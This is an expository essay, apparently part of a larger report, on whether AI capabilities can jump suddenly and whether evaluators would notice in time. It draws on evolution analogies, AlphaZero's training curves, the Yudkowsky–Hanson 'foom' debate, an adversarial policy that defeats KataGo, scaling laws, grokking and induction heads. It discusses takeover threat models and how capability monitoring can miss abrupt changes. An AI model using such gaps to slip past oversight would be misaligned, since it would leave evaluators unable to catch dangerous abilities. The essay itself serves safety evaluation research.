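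Human evolution is also a single case, and it is not a random sample. *What role should evolutionary analogies play* summarises an argument by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did. The existence of humans therefore proves that a search without foresight can produce general intelligence, but it is weaker evidence that this is easy. Abilities that evolved several times independently, such as complex learning and memory, are better evidence. No other lineage on Earth has reached human-level ability, so nobody can say whether a sudden rise is typical of lineages that do.

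### Autonomous learning

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who also works on neuroscience, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* he replaces it with a story about a designer called Ev, who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to leave many descendants. She gives them brains that learn and drives such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar. She tests them in Africa, then leaves them alone until 2025, when she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Ev stands for AI programmers, learning within a lifetime stands for training, and the 100,000 years stand for AI systems working without close supervision.

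The story assumes that 5,000 generations are too few for much new evolution, which is open to dispute. Its advantage is that the change comes from what Ev's creatures discover after she has finished designing them. The drives she gave people still work, since they still like sugar, but people have built a world in which those drives lead to behaviour she could not have predicted. It is less clear that she failed, since humans have not died out and most still want children. A designer who checked on them more often might have done better.

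What Byrnes calls autonomous learning matters most for the question of speed. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, though they received no new data. They generate ideas, select the good ones, and build on those. Byrnes thinks Pope explains how ideas spread but neglects selection and accumulation. People can select ideas using an outside check, such as an experiment or a proof-checking program, or using their own sense of whether an idea holds together, which Byrnes calls discernment. Discernment improves with practice and works in any field, including those where a proof checker is no help, such as law and military strategy. An AI that acquired it could therefore advance in many fields at once.

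In January 2025 Byrnes judged that public models did not yet combine all three to any significant degree. Models' later successes in mathematics are weak evidence that this has changed, because a proof checker can do the selection in that field. Byrnes guesses that the transition will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

He had first raised autonomous learning in a comment on Pope's essay, where another commenter saw no reason to expect it to improve more suddenly than other techniques. At that time it was less efficient than training on text, so developers had little reason to use it heavily until text ran short. The commenter accepted that an overnight switch to humanlike learning would be explosive. At one token (a word or part of a word) per second, 10 trillion tokens is about 317,000 years of experience. The disagreement is about how large the steps are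 between present methods and humanlike learning, and human evolution has no bearing on that.

### How the same bottleneck could lift in AI

Pope's contrast between evolution and AI holds better for training than for use. A model without lasting memory can work something out in one conversation and lose it by the next, and many copies can solve the same problem separately. In this respect, such models are more like animals than people.

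Developers are trying to change this, partly by letting models keep notes. *When Memories Get Good* reports that newer models are better at using notes and ignoring irrelevant ones, and predicts that this gradual approach will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, doubts that notes are enough, because he thinks real understanding has to be in the weights. He proposes training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks and asking it to extend the subject. He predicts that the model would fail, but nobody had run the experiment when he wrote. One commenter replies that a model could learn to write explanations suited to itself and build on those. Another points to a Sakana AI method in which a second network quickly turns new material into changes to the model's weights, but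 Byrnes doesn't think this qualifies as continual learning either.

People in the industry also disagree about how hard continual learning is to achieve. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever see its absence as a major obstacle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that it is easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

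A tester can check whether a system's learning accumulates without settling what counts as real learning. Suppose a system works through several batches of unfamiliar tasks and keeps its memory between them, while a fresh copy attempts each batch without that memory. If the fresh copy always succeeds on 40% of tasks and the first system rises to 50% and stays there, its memory gives it a fixed head start, like a lion cub's. If the first system instead goes from 50% to 60% to 70%, and the gains carry over to another field, its learning has begun to accumulate. The tester could also give one copy's memory to others and see whether the group improves faster than any copy working alone. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel expects AI systems within a decade or two that can copy and merge everything they learn. Humans have never been able to do this, and every child has to learn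 from the beginning.

The analogy gives some reason to run such tests, but it is of little use for forecasting. It shows that a modest change in what learners can keep may have enormous effects, but it doesn't help estimate when AI will undergo such a change or how long it would take. It is even weaker as evidence about AI goals, because natural selection never supervised what people learned, while developers can at least try to supervise their models. Pope's account also gives testers a reason for caution. If he is right that individual brains improved smoothly while culture took off, anyone testing early humans one at a time, each raised in isolation, would have missed the change.

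## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Human evolution left few records, but game-playing programs have ratings, and their developers save copies throughout training, so researchers can see how fast a program learned and what a tester would have noticed. People who expect sudden gains in AI often cite two programs that Google DeepMind presented in 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in days by playing against itself. AlphaZero used nearly the same method for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and surpassed the best chess program in hours.

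AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero followed AlphaGo, which had first learned from the moves of human experts. One version, AlphaGo Fan, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. A stronger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. The new programs learned without human games, starting with random moves and improving by self-play.

### How the training loop works

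The method appeared in *Nature* in October 2017, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues. A single neural network takes a board position and produces two outputs. One is a list of probabilities, *p*, for the possible moves. The other is a number, *v*, that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is, where +1 is a win and −1 a loss. The network's weights are random at first, so both outputs are worthless. Training then repeats five steps:

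1. **Search.** Before each move, the program explores a tree of possible continuations, with 1,600 simulations per move in AlphaGo Zero. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and that value counts toward the average for every move on the path. How often the search visited each move gives a new list of probabilities, π.
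2. **Play.** The program chooses moves for both sides according to π until the game ends. The rules determine the result, *z*.
3. **Record.** It stores each position with its π and *z*.
4. **Train.** An algorithm adjusts the weights to bring *p* closer to π and *v* closer to *z*.
5. **Repeat.** The improved network guides the next round of searches.

Training minimises this loss, in which θ stands for the weights:

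l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's. The third discourages large weights, to keep the network from memorising its games.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, to which the network gives probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The search looks ahead and changes these to 10%, 80% and 10%, which make up π. The network predicts a result of 0.2, and the player goes on to win, which counts as 1. The first term of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is −(0.1 ln 0.5 + 0.8 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.2), or about 1.19, and training can reduce it to about 0.64 by making the network's probabilities match those of the search.

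Each round of training improves the next because the search usually finds much better moves than the network would choose alone. By copying the search, the network learns to recognize immediately some of what previously took calculation. The next search uses this better network and so finds better moves again. The program always plays against itself, so its opponent never becomes too weak to learn from. And since the rules determine who won, the network can't keep overrating lost positions indefinitely.

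### The training runs

AlphaZero made the method more general by allowing for draws and no longer exploiting the symmetry of the Go board. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018) reports the full results. AlphaZero played against Stockfish (the 2016 computer chess champion), Elmo (the 2017 computer shogi champion) and AlphaGo Zero.

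| Run | Training time | Self-play games | Time to pass an earlier program | Result of a later match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days | 4.9 million | 36 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | about 40 days | 29 million | not reported | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
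| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | 2 hours (Elmo) | won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | 140 million | 30 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaGo Master was an intermediate version that learned partly from human games. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017.

Some accounts give different figures for AlphaZero because they rely on the preprint. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported a Go training run of 34 hours and 21 million games. Yamashita (2019), in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, pointed out that these figures had become 13 days and 140 million games in *Science*, while those for chess and shogi had stayed the same. In the preprint's chess match, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish,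 drew 72 and lost none, and ChessBase recalls an outcry that DeepMind had crippled Stockfish. In the later match, Stockfish had the same kind of hardware as in its championship and three hours per game. AlphaZero's score, counting draws as half a point, fell from 64% to about 57%.

The short training times also required a great deal of computing. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised TPU chips to generate its games and another 16 to train the network. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to about five years on a single chip, and the Go run is equivalent to nearly 180 years. AlphaGo Zero needed only four TPUs to play a match, but far more hardware to train. If a game lasts 200 moves and each move takes the reported 0.4 seconds, generating 4.9 million games in three days would need about 1,500 machines playing at once.

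### Hours of training and years of progress

To see how far a program was ahead of its predecessors, one has to compare programs over the years, since training time doesn't show this. The usual measure is the Elo rating. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has about a 75% chance of winning.

In chess, progress across programs was slow and regular. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the best program a rating of about 800 in 1957, a human beginner's level, and 2902 in 2006, above any human. By July 2020 the best rating was 3558. Ratings rose by roughly 45 points a year in both periods. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looks for jumps in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings from 1984 to 2018 and finds none equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The most notable jump equaled four years of progress and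 came in 2008, when the association adopted faster computers at about the same time as a strong new program arrived.

AlphaZero was not on that list, but its match against Stockfish allows a rough comparison. Its score of 57.45% corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points over a 2016 champion, or a little more than one year of ordinary progress. AI Impacts used one of DeepMind's graphs to put AlphaZero just below 3500 in 2017, and a conventional list had a program at 3529 by 2019. The scales may not match exactly, and frequent draws make differences between strong chess programs look smaller. Still, AlphaZero's strength seems to have been close to the existing trend, though it got there in a very different way from earlier programs such as Stockfish, which its developers had refined by hand over many years.

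Go is different. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level, which they had reached by 1987, to superhuman play in 2017. Ratings for early Go programs are poor because few of them entered tournaments, so it is hard to establish a trend. The AlphaGo versions, though, improved extremely fast:

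| Program | Date of match or publication | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | October 2017 | 5,185 |

That is 2,041 points in two years. At the rate chess programs improved, that gain would have taken about 45 years, although points in the two games aren't strictly comparable. Superhuman Go was less surprising than this suggests, because in 2011 Yamashita had extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted it in about four years, which was only a year too early. Progress did slow for a while between that prediction and AlphaGo. Part of the acceleration also came from DeepMind putting a large team and unusually large amounts of compute into a game that small groups and hobbyists had worked on before, so progress was less abrupt relative to effort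 than relative to time.

*AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a wiki page, raises the question of whether DeepMind itself saw a jump in Go ability. Ratings rose in several large steps between versions, but Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly during training. After three hours it played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. By 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals, and at 36 hours it surpassed AlphaGo Lee. DeepMind could watch this progress, but outsiders saw only the finished programs.

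The same tests show how much elicitation matters. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 3,055 when it played without search and simply chose the move its network rated most likely. Search added 2,130 points without changing the network's weights. Testing only the network would have placed the strongest Go program in the world slightly below AlphaGo Fan.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

For years Yudkowsky had debated the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", the idea that a single AI system could quickly outgrow the rest of the world. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted the new program as evidence for his side. As he understood it, Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge of each field and on components from many specialised companies, so no laboratory could pull far ahead in many fields at once. But a single laboratory had built AlphaGo Zero, and it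 played better than earlier versions with a simpler design and without the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries. Yudkowsky added that Go programs went from being no threat to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any AI redesigning itself. He admitted that he hadn't foreseen this and would have lost money betting against it.

Hanson replied that the question was how fast one system could gain on the whole world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was a good addition to them, but he saw no reason to think it was the last tool anyone would need. In his experience, most useful software combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and getting the details right is the hard part.

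DeepMind's experiments support Yudkowsky on the value of human knowledge and the importance of design. The team trained a second network of the same design to imitate human experts. The imitator predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program could beat it within a day of training. In another comparison, the team trained four network designs on the same games. Switching to a more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. A 600-point lead means winning about 97% of games. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists large individual innovations that greatly improved a system's performance among the things that could change Hanson's mind. These two design changes are candidates, at least within Go.

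One reader of the exchange suggested that if AI systems kept becoming more capable over many years without becoming more complicated, that would favour Yudkowsky, but that AlphaGo Zero was only a single data point. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting later on Yudkowsky's essay, noted that much the same could be said of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used a simple standard design and a great deal of compute to beat more specialised programs. Later evidence has therefore counted against Hanson's expectation that broad ability would need many hand-built parts. His main objection has held up better, because the speed at which a program masters one board game is weak evidence of how fast a single system could overtake the rest of the economy.

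### How skill grew during training

Playing strength is a single number and could rise smoothly while the underlying skills change abruptly. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied the network's internal activity as it learned chess over a million training steps. They tested for a large set of human chess concepts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, using positions from 100,000 human games. They fitted a simple formula to predict each concept from the activity in each layer of the network, and repeated this for copies saved throughout training. A good prediction suggests that the network computes something close to the concept, though the method can't prove that the network uses it.

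Many concepts began to appear at around 32,000 steps, and the program's choice of moves changed rapidly in the same period. The formula for Stockfish's overall assessment of a position was inaccurate at first, improved substantially only after 16,000 steps, and levelled off at 128,000. A second training run gave very similar results. Early in training, AlphaZero judged positions mainly by counting pieces, and subtler factors such as king safety became important later.

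At the speed of the nine-hour run, 32,000 steps take about 25 minutes, and most of the improvement in Stockfish's measure would fall between the 12th and 99th minutes. This is a small-scale example of many abilities appearing together, as optional claim 1a predicts for whole fields. The change from 16,000 to 128,000 steps looks sudden as a share of the analyzed run (about 11%), but much more gradual when counted as three doublings of training.

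AlphaGo Zero learned Go concepts in a different order from people. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only much later in training, after other concepts that people find more advanced, so a precursor test for ladders would have made it look less skilled than it was. Tests can also miss concepts that people don't have. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found patterns in AlphaZero's chess games that were absent from human games. It also extracted new concepts, which four leading grandmasters then studied.

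*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how playing strength depends on compute. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board, using boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 copies at different stages of training. He looked for "spikes" in performance, which might mean that a network had hit on some key insight, but found none. On the rising part of the performance curve, the best result for a given amount of compute improved by 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute. Results on small boards also predicted those on larger ones, and the predictions improved quickly as Jones added more small boards.

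Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar regularity in Connect Four and Pentago, and the best network size for a given amount of compute was predictable too. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains, a straight line on the Elo scale amounts to a power law in playing strength. If strength γ is defined so that player A beats player B with probability γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B), then Elo is 400 log₁₀ γ plus a constant, and Jones's 500 points per tenfold increase gives:

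γ ∝ C^(500/400) = C^1.25

Here C is training compute. Doubling it multiplies strength by about 2.4, so the player with twice the compute wins about 70% of games, close to Jones's figure of two-thirds.

Even with smooth scaling, a tester would have faced two problems. First, networks play no better than random below a minimum amount of compute, and that minimum rises fourfold each time the board grows by one row and column. Someone who tested only low-compute runs on a 9×9 board could see no sign of the coming improvement. Jones could forecast it because smaller boards offered an easier version of the same task. Second, the change was very fast even though the curve was predictable. Performance in individual runs followed an S-shaped curve from random play to a plateau, and on the largest board a network trained on a single graphics card could go from random to perfect play in under three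 hours.

### A weakness that ratings missed

Go programs that learn by this method can be superhuman on average and still have serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a powerful open-source program that also learned by self-play. They trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games when KataGo played at superhuman settings. The opponent wasn't good at Go in general, and amateurs could beat it. One of its methods was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surround the ring, a danger KataGo didn't detect until too late. People could learn this method and use it without a computer's help.

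This counts somewhat against Soares's idea that good reasoning tends to make a system competent everywhere. Self-play had corrected the mistakes that KataGo's own style of play exposed, but it had left a basic one that KataGo rarely exploited when playing itself. Testers therefore can't use a high average score over ordinary games to establish how a system will perform against someone looking for its weak points. Such gaps shouldn't be much comfort, though, since a system can be dangerous without being reliable in every situation.

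### How far the comparison goes

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had advantages that few real tasks offer. They had the exact rules of each game, so their search could compute the position each move would lead to. Nobody has a simulator that exact for a business negotiation or a biology laboratory. The reward was also perfectly accurate and took almost no computation, because a program can score a finished game. Developers can sometimes get close to this when they train language models on mathematics or code, but much useful work has no such automatic check.

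AlphaZero's generality is also easy to overstate, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. The method carried over from Go to chess, but no network trained on chess turned out to be good at shogi. A sharp left turn would require that kind of transfer. DeepMind's *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes such flexibility as a major challenge, since systems that mastered a skill often failed when the task changed slightly. The programs therefore show that ability in one field can rise from nothing to a superhuman level very quickly, but not that it can spread to other fields.

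Someone testing AlphaZero's chess once a week would almost certainly have seen random moves one week and a program stronger than the champion, Stockfish, the next. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of a nine-hour training run. A week has 168 hours, so a weekly test at a random time had about a 2% chance of falling within those four hours and about a 5% chance of falling within the whole run. The Go run lasted 13 days, but AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after 30 hours, so a weekly test had only about an 18% chance of falling before then.

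Testing more often would have revealed a steady climb in playing strength. AlphaGo Zero's training procedure did this automatically. Every 1,000 steps, it saved a new copy and played it against the best one so far in 400 games. The new copy replaced the best one only if it won more than 55% of them. DeepMind could have set an alarm at any rating and paused training when the system reached it. Without a pause, even an alarm at the start of AlphaZero's chess training would have come only four hours before it passed Stockfish. Such frequent testing is practical in Go and chess because every game produces a score within minutes. METR needs a week or more to measure one general-purpose model, and in that time DeepMind could have completed AlphaZero's chess training at least 18 times.

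## Experiments on pretraining

Developers can check a game-playing network's rating at any point in training. For a language model in pretraining, the nearest equivalent is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. When researchers train models of different sizes on the same data with the same methods, the loss falls with size along a smooth curve that they can extrapolate a long way. Scores on particular tasks are much less regular, and some abilities appear abruptly midway through training while the loss declines smoothly.

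### The loss curve

For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one, averaged over a large body of text. A loss of 2.53 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8%, and a loss of 2.13 to about 12%. The simplest scaling law, in the form given by OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), is:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is a floor on the loss, because text is partly unpredictable however large the model gets.

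A fuller version separates the number of parameters (the model's weights), N, from the number of training tokens, D. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted one to more than 400 models in 2022. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate this by recovering 240 of the results from a published graph and fitting the formula again. The original fit turned out to match the recovered data poorly, and the team later learned that one reason was a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. The new fit was:

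L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the second term is 0.357 and the third is 0.356, so the predicted loss is 2.53. Multiplying both N and D by ten takes about 100 times as much compute and lowers the predicted loss to 2.13. The table extends this by another factor of 100 in compute and adds the predictions of the original fit.

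| Parameters and tokens | Relative compute | Loss, refitted law | Loss, original fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 20 billion | 1 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion, 200 billion | 100 | 2.13 | 2.11 |
| 100 billion, 2 trillion | 10,000 | 1.96 | 1.90 |

The two fits agree on the smallest model but diverge for larger ones, mostly because they set different floors. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in new training runs. Scaling laws held even for models with 4 million parameters, as long as the researchers tried a few hundred training settings at each size, but independent estimates of the same law diverged from one another when extrapolated far from the data.

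Careful forecasts can still be very accurate. Marin's *About Delphi*, which describes a family of open models, reports a preregistered forecast that came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss, using 300 times less compute than that model's training run. The rate of improvement is less impressive than its predictability. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that under a 2020 scaling law, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%.

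### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI made the best-known forecasts of this kind. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, it predicted the model's final loss on a body of internal code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction was highly accurate. OpenAI also registered predictions for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

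For the coding forecast, OpenAI fitted a curve to the average logarithm of the pass rate, which requires every pass rate to be above zero. It therefore kept only problems that each of the smaller models could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. This means the forecast extrapolated abilities that the small models already had in a weak form. It excluded problems they never solved, which would matter most to someone worried about a sudden new ability.

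In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model has to say whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that good bets win and bad bets lose in all the worked examples in the prompt, but in the final question a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. A model that copies the pattern of the outcomes instead of reasoning about expected value will therefore answer wrongly. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on this task until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4.

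### From loss to task scores

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found that performance followed the loss in a simple way on 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores were noisy, had no trend, fell with scale, rose and fell, or improved suddenly. Only sudden improvement is the kind of jump Soares has in mind, so the other 61% is not an estimate of how many abilities arrive suddenly.

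Some of the irregularity came from the experiments themselves. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, gave an irregular curve in one project and a clean one in another that used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one project because the models tested there covered too narrow a range of losses.

A more optimistic result comes from Apple, where Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, kept more of the recipe constant. They held the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and fitted this curve to each of twelve benchmarks:

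−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, corrected for guessing where the questions are multiple-choice. Curves fitted to smaller runs predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times the compute, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on grade-school mathematics. Before fitting the curves, the team dropped results within five points of chance because they were too noisy. That is sensible for planning a training run, but the curve then begins only after the ability has become visible. Extrapolating by a factor of 6.7 is also modest compared with OpenAI's factor of 1,000.

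Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is hard to forecast, partly because doing so requires predicting the probability of each wrong answer as well as the right one. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% gets the question right if three wrong answers have 20% each, but gets it wrong if one wrong answer has 60%. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tracked individual questions across five model families. On a set of science questions, the raw log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Measuring the right answer's probability relative to the listed alternatives lowered that share to about 40%, and scoring the answers as right or wrong lowered it further.

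This bears on a long dispute about "emergent abilities", which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines as abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and so can't be predicted by extrapolation. Critics replied that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of the jumps. If a long answer counts as correct only when every token is right, the score stays near zero and then climbs fast, as in the earlier example of tasks that need one skill five times. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses this reasoning to derive a smooth law for task success from the loss on each token. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that continuous scores remove some jumps and leave others. The critics' point is of limited help for early warning, because testers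 can use a smooth underlying score only if they know in advance which one to watch, and people have usually found the right one after seeing the jump.

Overall loss often predicts specific abilities poorly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) instead proposes using the probabilities a model assigns to each token of an expert's solution. Model rankings by this method had a correlation of 0.81 with actual rankings on reasoning tests, compared with 0.36 for rankings by loss. But the method needs an expert solution, so it only works for tasks someone has already thought of. Abilities can also develop differently within the same overall trend. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compares 255 models and finds that risk behaviours related to capability and influence increased during pretraining, while adversarial ones did not.

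### The part played by chance

Most scaling studies train one model at each size. A number called the seed sets the model's random starting weights and usually the random order of its training data. The seed can determine whether a model learns a skill at all.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models with hundreds of different random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, models that could do the task and models that mostly failed. The clusters remained when the team replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure. As models grew, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. No model succeeded below a minimum size, which was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

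In a hypothetical example, a model has a 20% chance of learning some skill at one size, 50% at the next and 80% at the third. A developer that trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing a single clean jump, which is equally likely to come at the second model or the third. It also has a 20% chance of finding that some larger model lacks a skill that a smaller one had. The odds rise gradually with size, but the developer deploys one particular model, which either has the skill or lacks it.

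It is unclear how far this applies to large models, because training hundreds of them is too expensive. Zhao and colleagues approximated such an experiment by resetting the last part of a 500-million-parameter model 80 times and retraining it each time on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the results again split into two clusters. Models in the low cluster scored near zero, worse than random guessing, because they had not learned to answer in the required format. This looks more like a capability overhang than missing knowledge. A model three times the size learned the format every time.

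### Grokking and induction heads

The clearest cases of sudden generalization come from networks small enough to analyse in detail. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, stays near chance on other examples for a long time, and then quickly starts getting them right. The standard task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. If the count returns to 0 on reaching 7, then 5 + 4 = 2. A network can memorise the sums in its training data or learn a rule that works for every sum.

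In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule that small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) had learned. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the network turns each number into a rotation around a circle and combines the rotations with trigonometric identities. Adding the angles adds the numbers, and a full turn restarts the count. Because the rule uses rotations at only a few frequencies, the team could build two measures. Restricted loss keeps only those frequencies, to measure how well the network would do by the rule alone. Excluded loss removes them, to measure how well it would do without the rule.

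Both measures improved continuously before the jump in test accuracy. The rule had been developing during the long plateau, and accuracy rose as the network completed it and then got rid of its memorised answers. This is good evidence that a sudden result can have a gradual cause, but the measures are less useful as a warning. The team could define them only because it had already analysed the finished network, so a tester during the plateau would not have known which frequencies to look at. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive such measures only after training.

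Ordinary language models go through a similar change when they acquire induction heads. A head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. If a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" and later reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head finds the first occurrence and raises the probability of "Okafor". It relies on another head, in an earlier layer, that records which token came before each token. Since this works even for names that did not appear in the training data, it lets the model learn from its prompt without changing its weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) found that these heads form in a short window of training. During that window, models get better at predicting text that repeats an earlier sequence and worse at predicting tokens that break the repetition. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in the training settings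 that would explain the timing.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined saved copies of Pythia, a family of open models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very small, then jumped between one saved copy and the next, at a different time for each seed. The jump came earlier in larger models, on average. The team then took the copy from just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns in 16 of its heads with those from just after it. This recovered most of the gain, so these patterns were what the earlier copy lacked.

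Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether the earlier head could give warning of induction. He trained 30 tiny language models that differed only in their seeds. The appearance of the earlier head predicted when each model would acquire induction, with a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to that point. An alarm based on loss gave 50 steps of warning, so it effectively detected the change as it happened. The gradual rise in the model's performance before the leap did not predict when the leap would occur. With the rule fixed in advance, the forecast intervals then contained the actual time of the leap in 10 out of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 out of 10 runs in a new artificial language.

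Howe also tested his alarm for false positives. He designed a language in which the earlier head was useful for something else and trained ten models that could not acquire induction from it. The alarm went off for every one. Requiring a second signal, an early improvement on the task itself, removed the false alarms. In runs across several setups, the alarm came about 84% of the way through the training that led up to the new ability. Nobody has shown that this proportion holds for large models. If it did, the alarm for an ability acquired on day 60 of pretraining would come on about day 51, leaving nine days, which is roughly how long METR needs to measure one model.

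There are good reasons to doubt that this scales up to dangerous abilities. Researchers have known for years what an induction head is made of, but nobody has a comparable account of what a model needs to plan an attack on a computer network, which probably draws on many skills learned at different times. Researchers also can't rely on the overall loss to show the change. Suppose a new skill matters for one token in 100,000 and reduces the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The average loss falls by 0.00004. An error of 0.2%, which is excellent for a loss forecast, is about 0.004 on a loss of 2, or a hundred times as much. A loss curve that looks smooth could therefore contain thousands of these small jumps.

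### When the recipe changes

Nearly all of these forecasts vary the amount of training and hold the method fixed. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss because its small models used the same methodology. But developers often change their methods, and some changes have large effects. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the company's earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher using the same compute, because it was trained on four times as much data. Predicting ability from compute using models built like Gopher would have underestimated Chinchilla.

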